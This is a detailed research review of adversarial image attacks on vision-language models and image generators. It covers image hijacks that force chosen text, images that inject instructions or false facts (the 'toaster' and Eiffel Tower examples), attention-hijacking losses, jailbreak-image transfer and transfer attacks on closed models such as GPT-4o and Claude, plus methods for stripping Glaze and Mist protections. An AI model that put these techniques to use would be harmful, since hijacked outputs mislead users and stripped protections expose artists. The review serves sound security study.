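The results table doesn't state how large the perturbations could be, although the paper's other tests use limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. It is also unclear what counted as success. The paper describes string matching as suitable for this task but defines its success rate by GPT-4o's judgments, which might include near misses. The rates for Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical on four of the five prompts, which is strange for two unrelated models.

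Wang, Wang and colleagues ran another test that is easier to interpret. They perturbed 518 photographs so that a model, when asked whether an object in the picture was there, would answer that it wasn't. At 4/255, each of the four models gave this answer at least 98.9% of the time, compared with 0.3% to 6.7% without an attack.

The VMA paper calls its attack the first demonstration that an imperceptible perturbation can control each token of a model's output. *Image Hijacks* had already made models write exact sentences two years earlier, so VMA's advance is in the range of models, images and targets. Several of these papers also report that the same objective can make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

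### Instructions and false facts

A fixed sentence appears in only one reply. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) looked for an effect that would outlast the first reply. They considered a user who unknowingly passes on an altered image. They demonstrated their attacks on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT.

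The method exploits the fact that chat programs usually give the model the whole conversation so far at every turn, including the model's own replies. An attacker can therefore choose a first reply that is itself an instruction, such as "I will end every answer with the word toaster." That sentence is part of the input at the next turn, and the model may act on it. The perturbation only has to control the first reply, because the model's ordinary tendency to follow instructions then shapes the later ones.

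Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, point out that this approach works only if the program feeds the model's replies back to it, and that the user can see the instruction in the first reply. They also note that the 2023 work gives examples of the effect but no systematic evaluation, so it doesn't show how often the effect occurs.

Bailey and colleagues tried to make an image affect a model the way a written instruction would, using a method they call Prompt Matching. Their example was a statement that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome, next to the Colosseum. They gave LLaVA this statement along with tens of thousands of unrelated prompts, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answers. Then they removed the statement and optimised an image until the model produced similar probabilities.

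They matched probabilities because the text alone carries too little information. When asked for the capital of the United States, the model gives the same answer with or without the statement about the tower, but its output probabilities may shift slightly. Both groups had also tried the more direct method of moving the image's embeddings close to those of the written instruction. It didn't work, apparently because the model's embeddings of images and text lie in separate regions.

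The researchers asked the model 20 questions whose answers depend on where the tower is, and judged the answers by hand. All 20 answers placed the tower in Rome when the model was given the written statement, and 85% did when it was given an image that could be changed without limit. Some of these answers went beyond repeating the statement. When asked which river runs beside the tower, for example, the model named the Tiber.

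The success rate of the Eiffel Tower attack fell to 40% at 32/255, 10% at 16/255 and 5% at 8/255, or one question out of 20. At 8/255, the attack that made the model write an exact sentence had worked 99% of the time. The abstract of *Image Hijacks* says that every type of attack succeeds more than 80% of the time and needs only small perturbations. The Eiffel Tower attack does not meet both conditions at once.

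### Tone, language and opinion

A propagandist might prefer an answer that is relevant and plausible but slanted. Zhang and colleagues tried to produce such answers by giving each question its own target answer. For each of 15 photographs, they had ChatGPT write 100 questions, then answers that all shared some property, such as being positive or in Spanish. They used PGD on 40% of the questions to find one perturbation per photograph, with a budget of 32/255, that made these answers more probable. They then tested it on the other 60%.

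The table gives the percentage of answers that had the desired property. The three numbers in each cell are for the original photograph, the original photograph with a written instruction, and the perturbed photograph without the instruction.

| Property | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| Positive | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
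| Negative | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| Informal | 1 / 60 / 18 | 2 / 2 / 36 | 7 / 99 / 21 |
| Republican slant | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
| Democratic slant | 0 / 15 / 38 | 0 / 37 / 15 | 0 / 10 / 37 |

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve properties and conclude, generously, that the images do about as well as written instructions on all of them. The images did worse in several cases, and on InstructBLIP the "negative" images produced fewer negative answers than the original images did. Three of the other properties (English, formal and neutral) were already common without an attack, so high scores on them mean little. The scoring was also automated, with a classifier trained on tweets for sentiment and ChatGPT for political slant.

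Still, many of the increases are large, and ChatGPT judged at least 95% of the answers, on average, to be relevant to the question and to what the photograph showed. This relevance is the main difference from a fixed sentence, which a user would soon notice.

In the most surprising result, LLaVA answered in Spanish 21% of the time when given a perturbed image, but almost never when told to in writing. Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing the image to a soft prompt, a list of embeddings that developers tune directly to steer a language model. An image can produce embeddings that lie between those of actual tokens, which written words cannot do. An attacker cannot normally submit embeddings to someone else's model, but can submit an image that the vision encoder will turn into them. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that LLaVA's training on image descriptions suppressed abilities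 of the underlying language model, and that the perturbation restores them.

Here too, a smaller perturbation budget weakens the effect. On MiniGPT-4, halving the budget to 16/255 cut the share of positive answers from 44% to 26%, still above the 8% for the original photographs.

### The same image with another question

An attacker who posts an image online cannot know what people will ask about it, so a perturbation that works only with the question used to compute it is much less of a threat than its success rate suggests. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested whether perturbations also work with other questions, using four open models. They computed perturbations for 100 harmless image-question pairs with a budget of 16/255, then tried each image with its original question, five rewordings of it, and five questions that belonged to other images. The five target texts included "Hello, Good morning."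 and "Could you please repeat your question once more?", and only a character-for-character match counted as a success.

The table gives success rates in per cent for the original question, the rewordings and the unrelated questions, in that order. Attention Hijacking is their own method.

| Model | PGD | VMA | Attention Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69 / 52 / 24 | 99 / 51 / 9 | 98 / 86 / 67 |
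| InternVL-2.5 | 93 / 34 / 4 | 94 / 4 / <1 | 98 / 97 / 96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 27 / 12 / 2 | 86 / 15 / <1 | 88 / 79 / 66 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96 / 83 / 30 | 98 / 19 / <1 | 98 / 89 / 65 |

The objection holds for PGD and VMA when they optimize the image using only one question. On every model, VMA does better than PGD on the original question but worse on unrelated ones. VMA seems to fit the image more closely to one wording.

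Wang, Liu and colleagues looked for the reason in the model's attention. Each layer of a language model combines information from the tokens already in the sequence, and attention weights set how much each token contributes. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. During a PGD attack on InternVL-2.5, some heads in the middle layers shifted their weight from the question to the image. With a new question, this pattern survived when the attack still worked and broke down when it failed.

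Their method therefore adds a second term to the loss. For each target token and each selected head, it compares the average attention on an image token, A_image, with the average on a question token, A_text. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the penalty is

max(0, 1.5 − A_image / A_text)²

It disappears once an image token gets at least one and a half times as much attention as a question token. The method applies it to a random 40% of the attention heads in every layer and optimises over three versions of the question instead of one.

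A new question changes the output only if it shifts some target token's margin enough to put another token ahead. With a few approximations, Wang, Liu and colleagues show that this shift is at most a constant times the total attention on the question's tokens. If the model gives little attention to the question, the margin changes little and the target token stays in first place. They don't measure the constant, so they can explain why the penalty should help but not predict by how much.

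A test on InternVL-2.5, with a polite refusal as the target, shows which parts of the method matter. The full method succeeded on 99.6% of unrelated questions. The rate fell to 14% without the attention term, but only to 96% without the two extra versions of the question. With a different attention penalty, which pushed the model to spread all its attention evenly over the image and give none to the question, the rate was 20%. Drawing attention away from the text is evidently not enough, perhaps because such a strict penalty interferes with producing the target.

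An attention term is not always necessary, either. Bailey and colleagues did not use one, and their image produced the exact sentence for 99% of unseen instructions at half this budget. They achieved this by training on tens of thousands of instructions, whereas Attention Hijacking needs three questions and 300 steps. The two studies used different models and targets, and neither compared the two methods. In answer to the objection, both show that an attacker can make one image work across many questions by planning for it from the start.

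### Longer targets and altered files

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested how much text an image can control by using random lists of everyday words as targets, beginning "apple chair river happy walk". Such lists are hard targets because grammar and meaning can't be used to predict the next word. On InternVL-2.5, the success rate with the original question stayed above 90% for lists of up to 60 words. Success rates fell as the lists grew towards 100 words, and fell most with unrelated questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues also list target length as a limitation of VMA.

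In the test with the polite refusal, Attention Hijacking still succeeded on 93% of unrelated questions when the perturbation budget was reduced to 8/255, and on 74% at 4/255.

Ordinary handling of the image file reduces the attack's success more. JPEG compression, which websites often apply to uploaded pictures, cut the 99.6% success rate on unrelated questions to 62%. Rotating the image cut it to 70%, and cropping to 74%. The slanted answers were more fragile. After JPEG compression, the share of positive answers that Zhang and colleagues got from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 33%, and the share of negative answers fell from 33% to 7%, below the 16% they got with unaltered photographs.

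## Can a perturbed image control what an image generator produces?

To fool a classifier or a language model, a perturbation only has to make the attacker's chosen label or token rank first. An image generator outputs a whole picture instead of a ranking, so an attacker who wants a toaster where there was a banana has to shift thousands of output values together. Researchers managed something like this with small generators in 2016 and 2017. Work on the larger diffusion models that now edit photographs has mostly aimed to protect pictures by making edits fail, which is much weaker evidence of control than producing a chosen picture.

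### Redrawing one picture as another

An autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers called the latent representation, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that list. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) used lists of 20 numbers for handwritten digits from MNIST and 100 for SVHN, a collection of small photographs of house numbers. Because the decoder works only from the list, it draws a "0" if a perturbed "4" gets the same list as a "0".

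Their attack therefore aims at the list. With E for the encoder and T for the target picture, it minimises

difference between E(X + δ) and E(T) + C · size of δ

where C balances reaching the target against keeping the change small. For an ordinary autoencoder, the difference is the straight-line distance between the two lists. A variational autoencoder's encoder gives each latent number a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single value, so the attack compares probability distributions, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the spreads are equal, this comes to (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2σ² for each latent number, and a mismatch costs more where the spread is narrow.

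Tabacof and colleagues took 25 random pairs of original and target pictures and tried 100 values of C on each. Changes of the size that fools a classifier barely affected the reconstructions. With larger changes, the output moved towards the target roughly in proportion to the change in the input, until the two lists matched. They had hoped for a sudden jump but didn't find one. By tuning C by hand, they found some inputs that still resembled the original but whose outputs approached the target.

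They found the same proportional trade-off inside classifiers, where the final conversion from log-odds to probability hides it. Moving the log-odds of "toaster" from −3 to +3 raises its probability from 5% to 95% and changes the label to "toaster". An autoencoder has no such step, so a reconstruction halfway to the target may just be a confused mix of two pictures.

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latent representations instead of pictures. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder draws something else. They compared three ways of doing this, each with full access to the model:

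- Train a classifier on the latent representations and fool that.
- Match the output picture to the target's reconstruction.
- Match the latent representation to the target's, much as Tabacof and colleagues did.

Fooling the classifier worked least well. On MNIST it gave the target label every time, but many reconstructions did not look like the target digit. On house numbers, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros when the attack matched latent representations, and only about 5 of 100 when it matched output pictures. Matching outputs was also slower, at 895 seconds per thousand images against 242, because every step required a full reconstruction. But it did as well as matching latent representations on MNIST and slightly better on small photographs of faces, so neither method is better in general. Tabacof and colleagues had also tried to attack the output, but got only blurred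 images.

These reconstructions count as chosen content, but the perturbations were not faint. The typical change to a value was about 13 brightness steps out of 255 for house numbers and 27 for MNIST, assuming image values run from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size had no significant effect on the MNIST reconstructions, so the effect depended on how the perturbation was calculated. Still, some perturbations made the input itself partly resemble the target. Of twelve perturbed house numbers that Kos and colleagues printed, two already looked like zeros to a person and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero.

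### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise. In training, developers mix random noise n into a picture z and teach a network, the denoiser, to predict the noise from the mixture

√a · z + √(1 − a) · n

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser many times. Each pass removes some of the predicted noise, and the user's prompt guides every pass.

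Stable Diffusion, the open model in most of the experiments below, does this on latent representations, which makes it faster. Its editing procedure has four stages:

1. An encoder compresses the photograph into a latent representation.
2. The program adds noise to it.
3. The denoiser removes the noise step by step, following a prompt such as "a black cow on the beach".
4. A decoder turns the result back into a picture.

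A user can also supply a mask to keep part of the photograph unchanged. The edit resembles the original because some of the original remains after noise is added. At a = 0.25, for example, the mixture contains the photograph's latent representation at half strength. An attacker who shifts that representation will therefore also affect the edit.

### PhotoGuard's two routes

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, proposed that people perturb their own photographs before posting them, so that other people's edits come out unrealistic. Their method, known as PhotoGuard, uses PGD in either of two ways. With f for the whole editor, the objectives are:

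- Encoder attack: choose δ to minimise ‖E(X + δ) − E(grey image)‖².
- Diffusion attack: choose δ to minimise ‖f(X + δ) − grey image‖².

The encoder attack is close to what Tabacof and colleagues did to autoencoders. It leaves the denoiser and the prompt alone, so the editor still follows the prompt. Salman and colleagues tried to edit an image of two men watching tennis so that the men appeared at a wedding. After the encoder attack, the result still showed two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws, while after the diffusion attack it showed no suits.

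The diffusion attack takes far more computation than the encoder attack. Each PGD step must run the editor and then compute gradients back through the denoising. With the 100 denoising steps they used for editing, 200 PGD steps would require running the denoiser 20,000 times, compared with 200 runs of the encoder. The full calculation did not fit in the 40 gigabytes of memory on their largest processor, so they computed gradients through only a few denoising steps.

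They tested both attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual 8/255. For 60 edits, they compared the result on the altered photograph with the result on the original. SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical pictures. FID compares the statistics of two sets of pictures, and a higher value means the sets are less alike.

| Change to the photograph | FID | SSIM |
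|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 82.6 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

Random noise alone lowered SSIM to 0.75, and the calculated perturbations lowered it by a further 0.17 in the encoder attack and 0.25 in the diffusion attack. Both scores measure how far an edit strayed from the normal edit, not how close it came to the grey target. The results therefore show that the attacks spoil edits, but not that they produce the chosen image. A toaster's latent representation could replace the grey one in the formula, but the experiments did not include a target of that kind.

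The test also fixed the random noise in a way that favours the protection. For each photograph, Salman and colleagues searched for a starting noise that gave a realistic edit of the original, then reused it on the protected copy. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but a real editor could try other starting noises until one worked.

Salman and colleagues warned that the protection might not survive cropping, filtering or rotating the photograph, and might not work on later models. They suggested that developers offer the protection themselves and train each new model to keep responding to old perturbations. Within two months, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) showed that saving a protected photograph as a compressed JPEG defeated the encoder attack, so the editor could again keep the original subject and follow the prompt.

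### Protection against fine-tuning

PhotoGuard is meant to protect a photograph from someone who runs a finished model on it. To produce new pictures of a particular person, or in a particular artist's style, people usually fine-tune the model first, training it a little further on a few examples. A protective perturbation then has to work by affecting that training, which is, strictly speaking, a small case of data poisoning.

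*Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) perturbs photographs to disrupt models made with DreamBooth, a popular fine-tuning method that teaches a model to associate a rare word with one person. The target model does not exist yet, because someone will create it later from the perturbed photographs, so the method simulates its training on a surrogate model. In the alternating version, each round fine-tunes a temporary copy of the surrogate on clean photographs, uses PGD to find perturbations that increase the copy's denoising error, and then fine-tunes the surrogate itself on the perturbed photographs. The gradient is computed from the error at single denoising steps, so it does not have to be traced back through a whole generation.

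This attack is untargeted. Van Le and colleagues count the protection as successful if the generated pictures are badly distorted, show no recognisable person or show the wrong one. They report that it broke every DreamBooth attempt in their controlled settings on two sets of face photographs and left prominent flaws in the pictures. This is strong evidence that a perturbation can spoil the output under those conditions, but it provides no evidence that one can control what the model produces.

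*Glaze* (2023) comes closer to a chosen output. It uses an existing program to redraw an artwork in another style, such as Van Gogh's, and then perturbs the original so that its features match the redrawn version. If Φ extracts the features and S is the redrawn artwork, it minimises

‖Φ(X + δ) − Φ(S)‖² + α · max(visible change − p, 0)

The second term penalises visible change above a limit p, as measured by a program that approximates human perception. The original and S show the same scene, so the perturbation mainly targets style. According to *Glaze*, general-purpose perturbations waste much of the allowed change on shapes and positions, and a generator's features are also harder to shift than a face recogniser's because they must hold enough information to rebuild the picture. Protecting one artwork took 1.2 minutes on a graphics processor.

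In principle, a model fine-tuned on the protected art should then produce pictures in the target style. But *Glaze* also argues that an incoherent blend of two styles is enough to make an imitation useless. Over 93% of the artists surveyed believed that Glaze protected against imitation. Their answers are evidence that the imitations failed, but not that the pictures had the target style.

*Nightshade* (2023) describes a larger-scale method, which poisons a text-to-image model's training data to change its response to particular prompts. If a developer trains a model on many pictures captioned "banana" that carry the features of toasters, the model may draw toasters when anyone asks for a banana. The generator would then produce chosen content because of what it learned in training, so a finished model that never trained on those pictures would be unaffected. The stated hope is that this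 risk will push developers towards licensing their training data.

### Can people remove the protection?

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, a tool that also disturbs the encoder. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, protected 18 works by each, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected works, both as they were and after trying to remove the protection with four different methods. The most effective method, Noisy Upscaling, adds random noise to the artwork and then enlarges it with a program trained to turn noisy pictures into clean, larger ones. This removes much of the protective perturbation along with the added noise.

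For each of ten prompts, five paid online workers compared a picture from the model trained on protected art with one from a model trained on unprotected art, answering separate questions about quality and style. The success rate is the share of answers in which they preferred the picture from the model trained on protected art. A rate of 50% would mean the protection had no noticeable effect, and a rate near 0% would mean it worked.

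The median for Noisy Upscaling was above 40% against every tool. Even when no one tried to remove the protection, pictures from models trained on Glaze-protected art won 30% of comparisons, whereas the original results for Glaze implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning program, which an artist can't control.

They conclude that their best methods give pictures that are on average indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected art. That slightly overstates the result for Noisy Upscaling alone, which stayed below 50%. They also report a "best of four" result that beat the unprotected baseline, but it picks the most successful of four methods for each picture and compares it with a single baseline attempt. Even if each method only matched the baseline, the best of four would win more than half the time. The study still shows that all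 three tools lose most of their effect to methods that need little skill. The protection varied a lot between artists and seemed strongest for those the model imitated badly even without protection.

Glaze's developers had objected that the evaluation of IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, relied on automated scores and that IMPRESS did poorly on contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues met both objections. They used human judges, and Noisy Upscaling scored 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones. The judges were not artists, because most of the artists they approached did not want to take part. Hönig and colleagues sent their findings to Glaze's developers before publication, and the developers released version 2.1 to counter these specific methods. Hönig and colleagues point out that an update can't protect copies that someone has already downloaded, and future removal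 methods can adapt to it.

Anyone can use the protection tools, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, ran them on ordinary pictures to get matching protected and unprotected copies. They then trained an autoencoder on these pairs to reproduce only the perturbation. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed measures how much information the reconstructed perturbation contains, flags the picture as protected if the amount exceeds a threshold, and subtracts the perturbation.

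LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade-protected pictures and wrongly flagged no unprotected ones. These figures don't measure how well it removes the protection, but detection alone would let a developer discard poisoned pictures before training. According to the LightShed project page, people have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times in total. The page presents the work as a chance to develop better protections.

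### Tests from 2026

Removing a protective perturbation now takes little effort. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with prompts such as "Denoise this image". They tested GPT-4o's image generator and four open models, including FLUX, and found that the more capable models generally removed more of the perturbation.

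In one test, Pleimling and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. An automated classifier put Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3% of the resulting pictures. The figure rose to 74.6% when they first cleaned the paintings with FLUX, and to 48.2% when they used an older, specialised removal method. They say this makes Mist ineffective. Yet Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess for only 4.1% of pictures after cleaning, which is hard to interpret without the same figure for unprotected paintings.

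In another test, 15 people compared pictures generated from photographs of cats. Pictures from unprotected photographs beat those from photographs cleaned by LightShed more than 85% of the time, so LightShed seems to have failed against Mist. Pictures from photographs cleaned by GPT-4o depicted cats better than even those from unprotected photographs. This suggests that GPT-4o repaints photographs as well as cleaning them, which may suit someone who wants an attractive cat better than someone copying an artist's brushwork. Even when Mist's protection was left in place, pictures from protected and unprotected photographs did not differ significantly in quality. The test could easily have missed a difference, with about 20 pairs per comparison, but the result leaves some doubt about how well Mist had protected the photographs.

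Pleimling and colleagues then tried to protect faces from manipulation with a perturbation that their own method could not remove. They ran the cleaning model during the search for this perturbation, using 17 pictures on which removal had worked before. Removal still worked on 83% of them.

Image-to-video generators, which animate a single photograph, are harder to disrupt. According to *Immune2V* (Long, Kara and colleagues, 2026), this is because encoding the video dilutes the perturbation across later frames and the text prompt keeps pulling the result back towards what the user asked for. The paper's method counters both effects. In its printed examples, a face becomes severely distorted and a moving train falls apart. An earlier method, I2VGuard, pushed the generator's internal representation towards that of a black video, but *I2V-DETACH* (2026) describes I2VGuard's purpose as degrading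 the motion and fidelity of the result. Both methods aim to spoil the video rather than make it show a scene the protector chose.

All of these perturbations depend on gradients from some model. *MIRAGE* (2026) notes that most of the strongest image editors are black-box, so anyone protecting a photograph from one of them has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the editor.

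## Does an image made against one model work on another?

The companies behind GPT, Gemini and Claude do not release the models' weights. An attacker could estimate gradients by querying such a model many times, but computing the perturbation on a public surrogate model is much cheaper. How well keeping the weights secret protects a closed model therefore depends largely on whether the resulting images transfer to it.

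The published results seem to conflict. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) got GPT-4o to describe most of their perturbed photographs as if they showed something else. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found almost no transfer among more than 40 open vision-language models, even between models with the same vision encoder. The two groups wanted different kinds of output, which may explain the difference.

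### Matching an embedding

Most transfer attacks on closed vision-language models compute the perturbation without using a language model. An attacker who wants a banana described as a toaster perturbs a photograph of the banana until a public vision encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as a photograph of a toaster. If the closed model's encoder responds similarly, its language model will describe a toaster.

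Besides the embeddings for the tiles, encoders such as CLIP produce one that summarises the whole picture. The attack usually works on the summary and measures closeness by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. With E for the surrogate encoder, the attacker chooses δ to maximise

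cos(E(X + δ), E(T))

while no entry of δ exceeds ε. The target can also be a caption, because CLIP's training gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings.

Li and colleagues credit Zhao and colleagues with pioneering this approach for VLMs in their 2023 attack, AttackVLM, and with showing that a target picture works better than a target caption. Later tests only partly support that finding. In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance* (2025), Cao, Li and colleagues tested both on five open models. On all five, target pictures did better when the aim was a new description of the whole image, but target captions did better when the aim was a false answer to one question.

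### Several surrogates and random crops

A perturbation can score well on one encoder by exploiting its peculiarities, and it then fails against another. Li and colleagues saw signs of this in earlier failed attacks. The perturbations looked much like uniform noise, and closed models often described the images vaguely, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract". On Gemini 2.0, 45% to 76% of failures, depending on the attack, produced such descriptions. The model had evidently detected something odd about the image, but not the content the attacker intended.

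Their own method, M-Attack, makes two changes. At each of 300 steps it cuts a random crop covering between half and all of the perturbed image, enlarges it to full size and compares that with the target. It also averages the similarity over m surrogates:

(1/m) Σⱼ cos(Eⱼ(crop(X + δ)), Eⱼ(T))

A pattern that works only at one position and scale will do badly on the next crop, so the search has to produce details that an encoder recognises wherever they appear. When Li and colleagues left out the cropping, the perturbed image matched the target more closely on the surrogates but fooled closed models less often. Rotating or shifting the image instead of cropping it worked fairly well, while varying the colours helped much less.

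The surrogates were three versions of CLIP, with tiles of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. The versions with small tiles contributed fine detail, and the one with large tiles preserved the overall structure. Using a single surrogate cut success by about 40%.

Variety among the surrogates may matter more than their number. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten small image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations computed on one transferred to the others, and using three, five or seven surrogates seemed to make no difference.

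### How often closed models give the target description

Li and colleagues judged each attack by having the closed model describe both the perturbed photograph and the target picture. A language model then scored how similar the two descriptions were, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. They used 100 photographs and also tested earlier attacks. One of these, *AnyAttack* (2024), pretrains on LAION-400M, a huge collection of web images, so that it can turn any photograph into an attack aimed at any target.

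The table gives success rates in per cent for budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, in that order.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 / 1 / 2 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| *AnyAttack* | 5 / 13 / 42 | 5 / 14 / 48 | 2 / 6 / 23 |
| Li and colleagues | 26 / 82 / 95 | 11 / 46 / 78 | 1 / 5 / 29 |

These models are now old, and the highest success rates need the largest allowed perturbation. The attack also seldom conveys the whole target picture, though it usually changes the subject of the description. The threshold for a match was low, and as a stricter check Li and colleagues gave each target picture several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and counted how many of them the description conveyed. On GPT-4o at 16/255, 82% of descriptions matched at least one keyword, 54% matched more than half and 13% matched all of them. The looser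 threshold had counted 95 of every 100 photographs as successes, so at least 13 of those 95 descriptions matched none of the target's keywords.

Versions of the models that reason at length before answering were no safer. At 16/255, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's o1 and 35% of the time on the reasoning version of Claude 3.7. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning happens only in text, after the same vision components have misread the picture.

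Cao and colleagues attempted the harder task of changing a VLM's answer to one question without changing its answers about the rest of the image. In one example, the VLM says that a crate beside some apples is made of metal, but still answers correctly that there are ripe apples. Their surrogate includes a projector called a Q-Former, which condenses an image into 32 embeddings. The attack takes the embedding closest to the target text and moves it even closer. A second version also keeps the 29 embeddings least related to the text near their original values.

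At 8/255, with 100 images, the first version succeeded on 24% of questions with OpenAI's GPT and 15% with Google's Gemini. The best earlier method reached 18% and 8%. These differences of six and seven questions could be partly luck. The second version succeeded slightly less often, but GPT answered 92% of the unrelated questions correctly and Gemini 96%, compared with 87% and 91% for the first version. Specific false answers seem to transfer much less easily than a new overall subject, although the methods and questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

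### Models from 2026

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) kept the random crops and added three refinements. ("MLLM", short for multimodal large language model, means the same as VLM here.) The search starts with a coarse version of the target picture, 56 pixels across, then moves to 112 and 224 pixels. It matches embeddings from the surrogates' middle layers as well as the last one. Within those layers it uses only the 60% of tiles that most resemble the target, because photographs of a banana and a toaster will not correspond tile by tile.

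The tests used five surrogates, 1,000 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255, and a language model again compared the descriptions. The targets were six closed models: Claude 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 2.5 and 3.1, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Wang, Ma and colleagues report that their attack transferred better than seven earlier ones, including M-Attack. This suggests that the methods are still improving, but an attack that beats earlier ones can still fail often on the newest models.

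In October 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues reported in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that their attack consistently outperforms earlier ones on both open and closed models. They name GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the commercial models now in wide use. Their method groups the tile embeddings of each picture into clusters and pairs the clusters by optimal transport, which finds the matching between two sets with the smallest total difference. The standard form requires a match for every cluster, even if the toaster picture has nothing like the banana's stalk, so they relax this rule where the match is poor. They also vary brightness and colour balance during the search, so that the perturbation depends less on how one encoder handles them.

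The designers of each attack ran these comparisons themselves, and Xiaojun Jia is an author of both papers, so the two are not independent confirmations. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) offers some separate evidence by printing answers that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave through their ordinary browser interfaces. All three describe a perturbed photograph of a pizza in terms of elephants. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack works.

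### When the attacker has the right encoder

An attacker who knows which public vision encoder a model uses might need only that encoder to make an adversarial image. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested this on four small open models. They had white-box access to each model's own encoder and ignored its language model, so the results do not measure transfer to a different encoder. The method needs far less computation than attacking the whole model. On Qwen2.5-VL, making a perturbed image took about 100 seconds, while a search through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

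Zini and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs with random target pictures, and a small language model judged whether the description of each altered photograph had the same main idea as the description of its target. With changes limited to about 13 brightness steps, the targeted attack succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Untargeted attacks, which only had to change the description, succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. The untargeted results lack a comparison with random noise, so the attack may not have caused some of those changes.

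Surprisingly, attacks with the correct encoder did worse than the best transfer attack on GPT-4o. They used a shorter search (50 steps instead of 300) and no random crops, and their judge was probably stricter. On Phi-3.5-Vision, even four times the budget did not help, so the search itself may have failed. Whatever the cause, access to the correct encoder is not enough to make a targeted attack reliable.

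### The failure to find transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues used a different loss. They wanted images that would make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, so they maximised the probability of particular answers, as in the exact-text attacks on open models. They computed each image on one of 30 open VLMs, which differed in vision encoder, language model and safety training. They also varied the starting image and the set of texts. They used Claude 3 Opus to score the answers.

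Within 500 gradient steps, every image worked on the model used to compute it. None had a clear effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. The researchers then computed images on three groups of eight VLMs. Each image worked on all eight models in its group but on no others.

Images transferred only between closely related models. Four VLMs started with identical weights in all their parts and differed only in whether their training included extra data. An image computed on one of them raised the score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original. Further training of the same model also weakened the effect. After three passes through the training data, an image computed after the first pass raised the score only from about 30% to about 40%. However, when the researchers computed an image on eight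 close relatives of a target model together, it worked almost as well as it could on most targets. The exception was a model whose projector had gone through a separate first stage of training.

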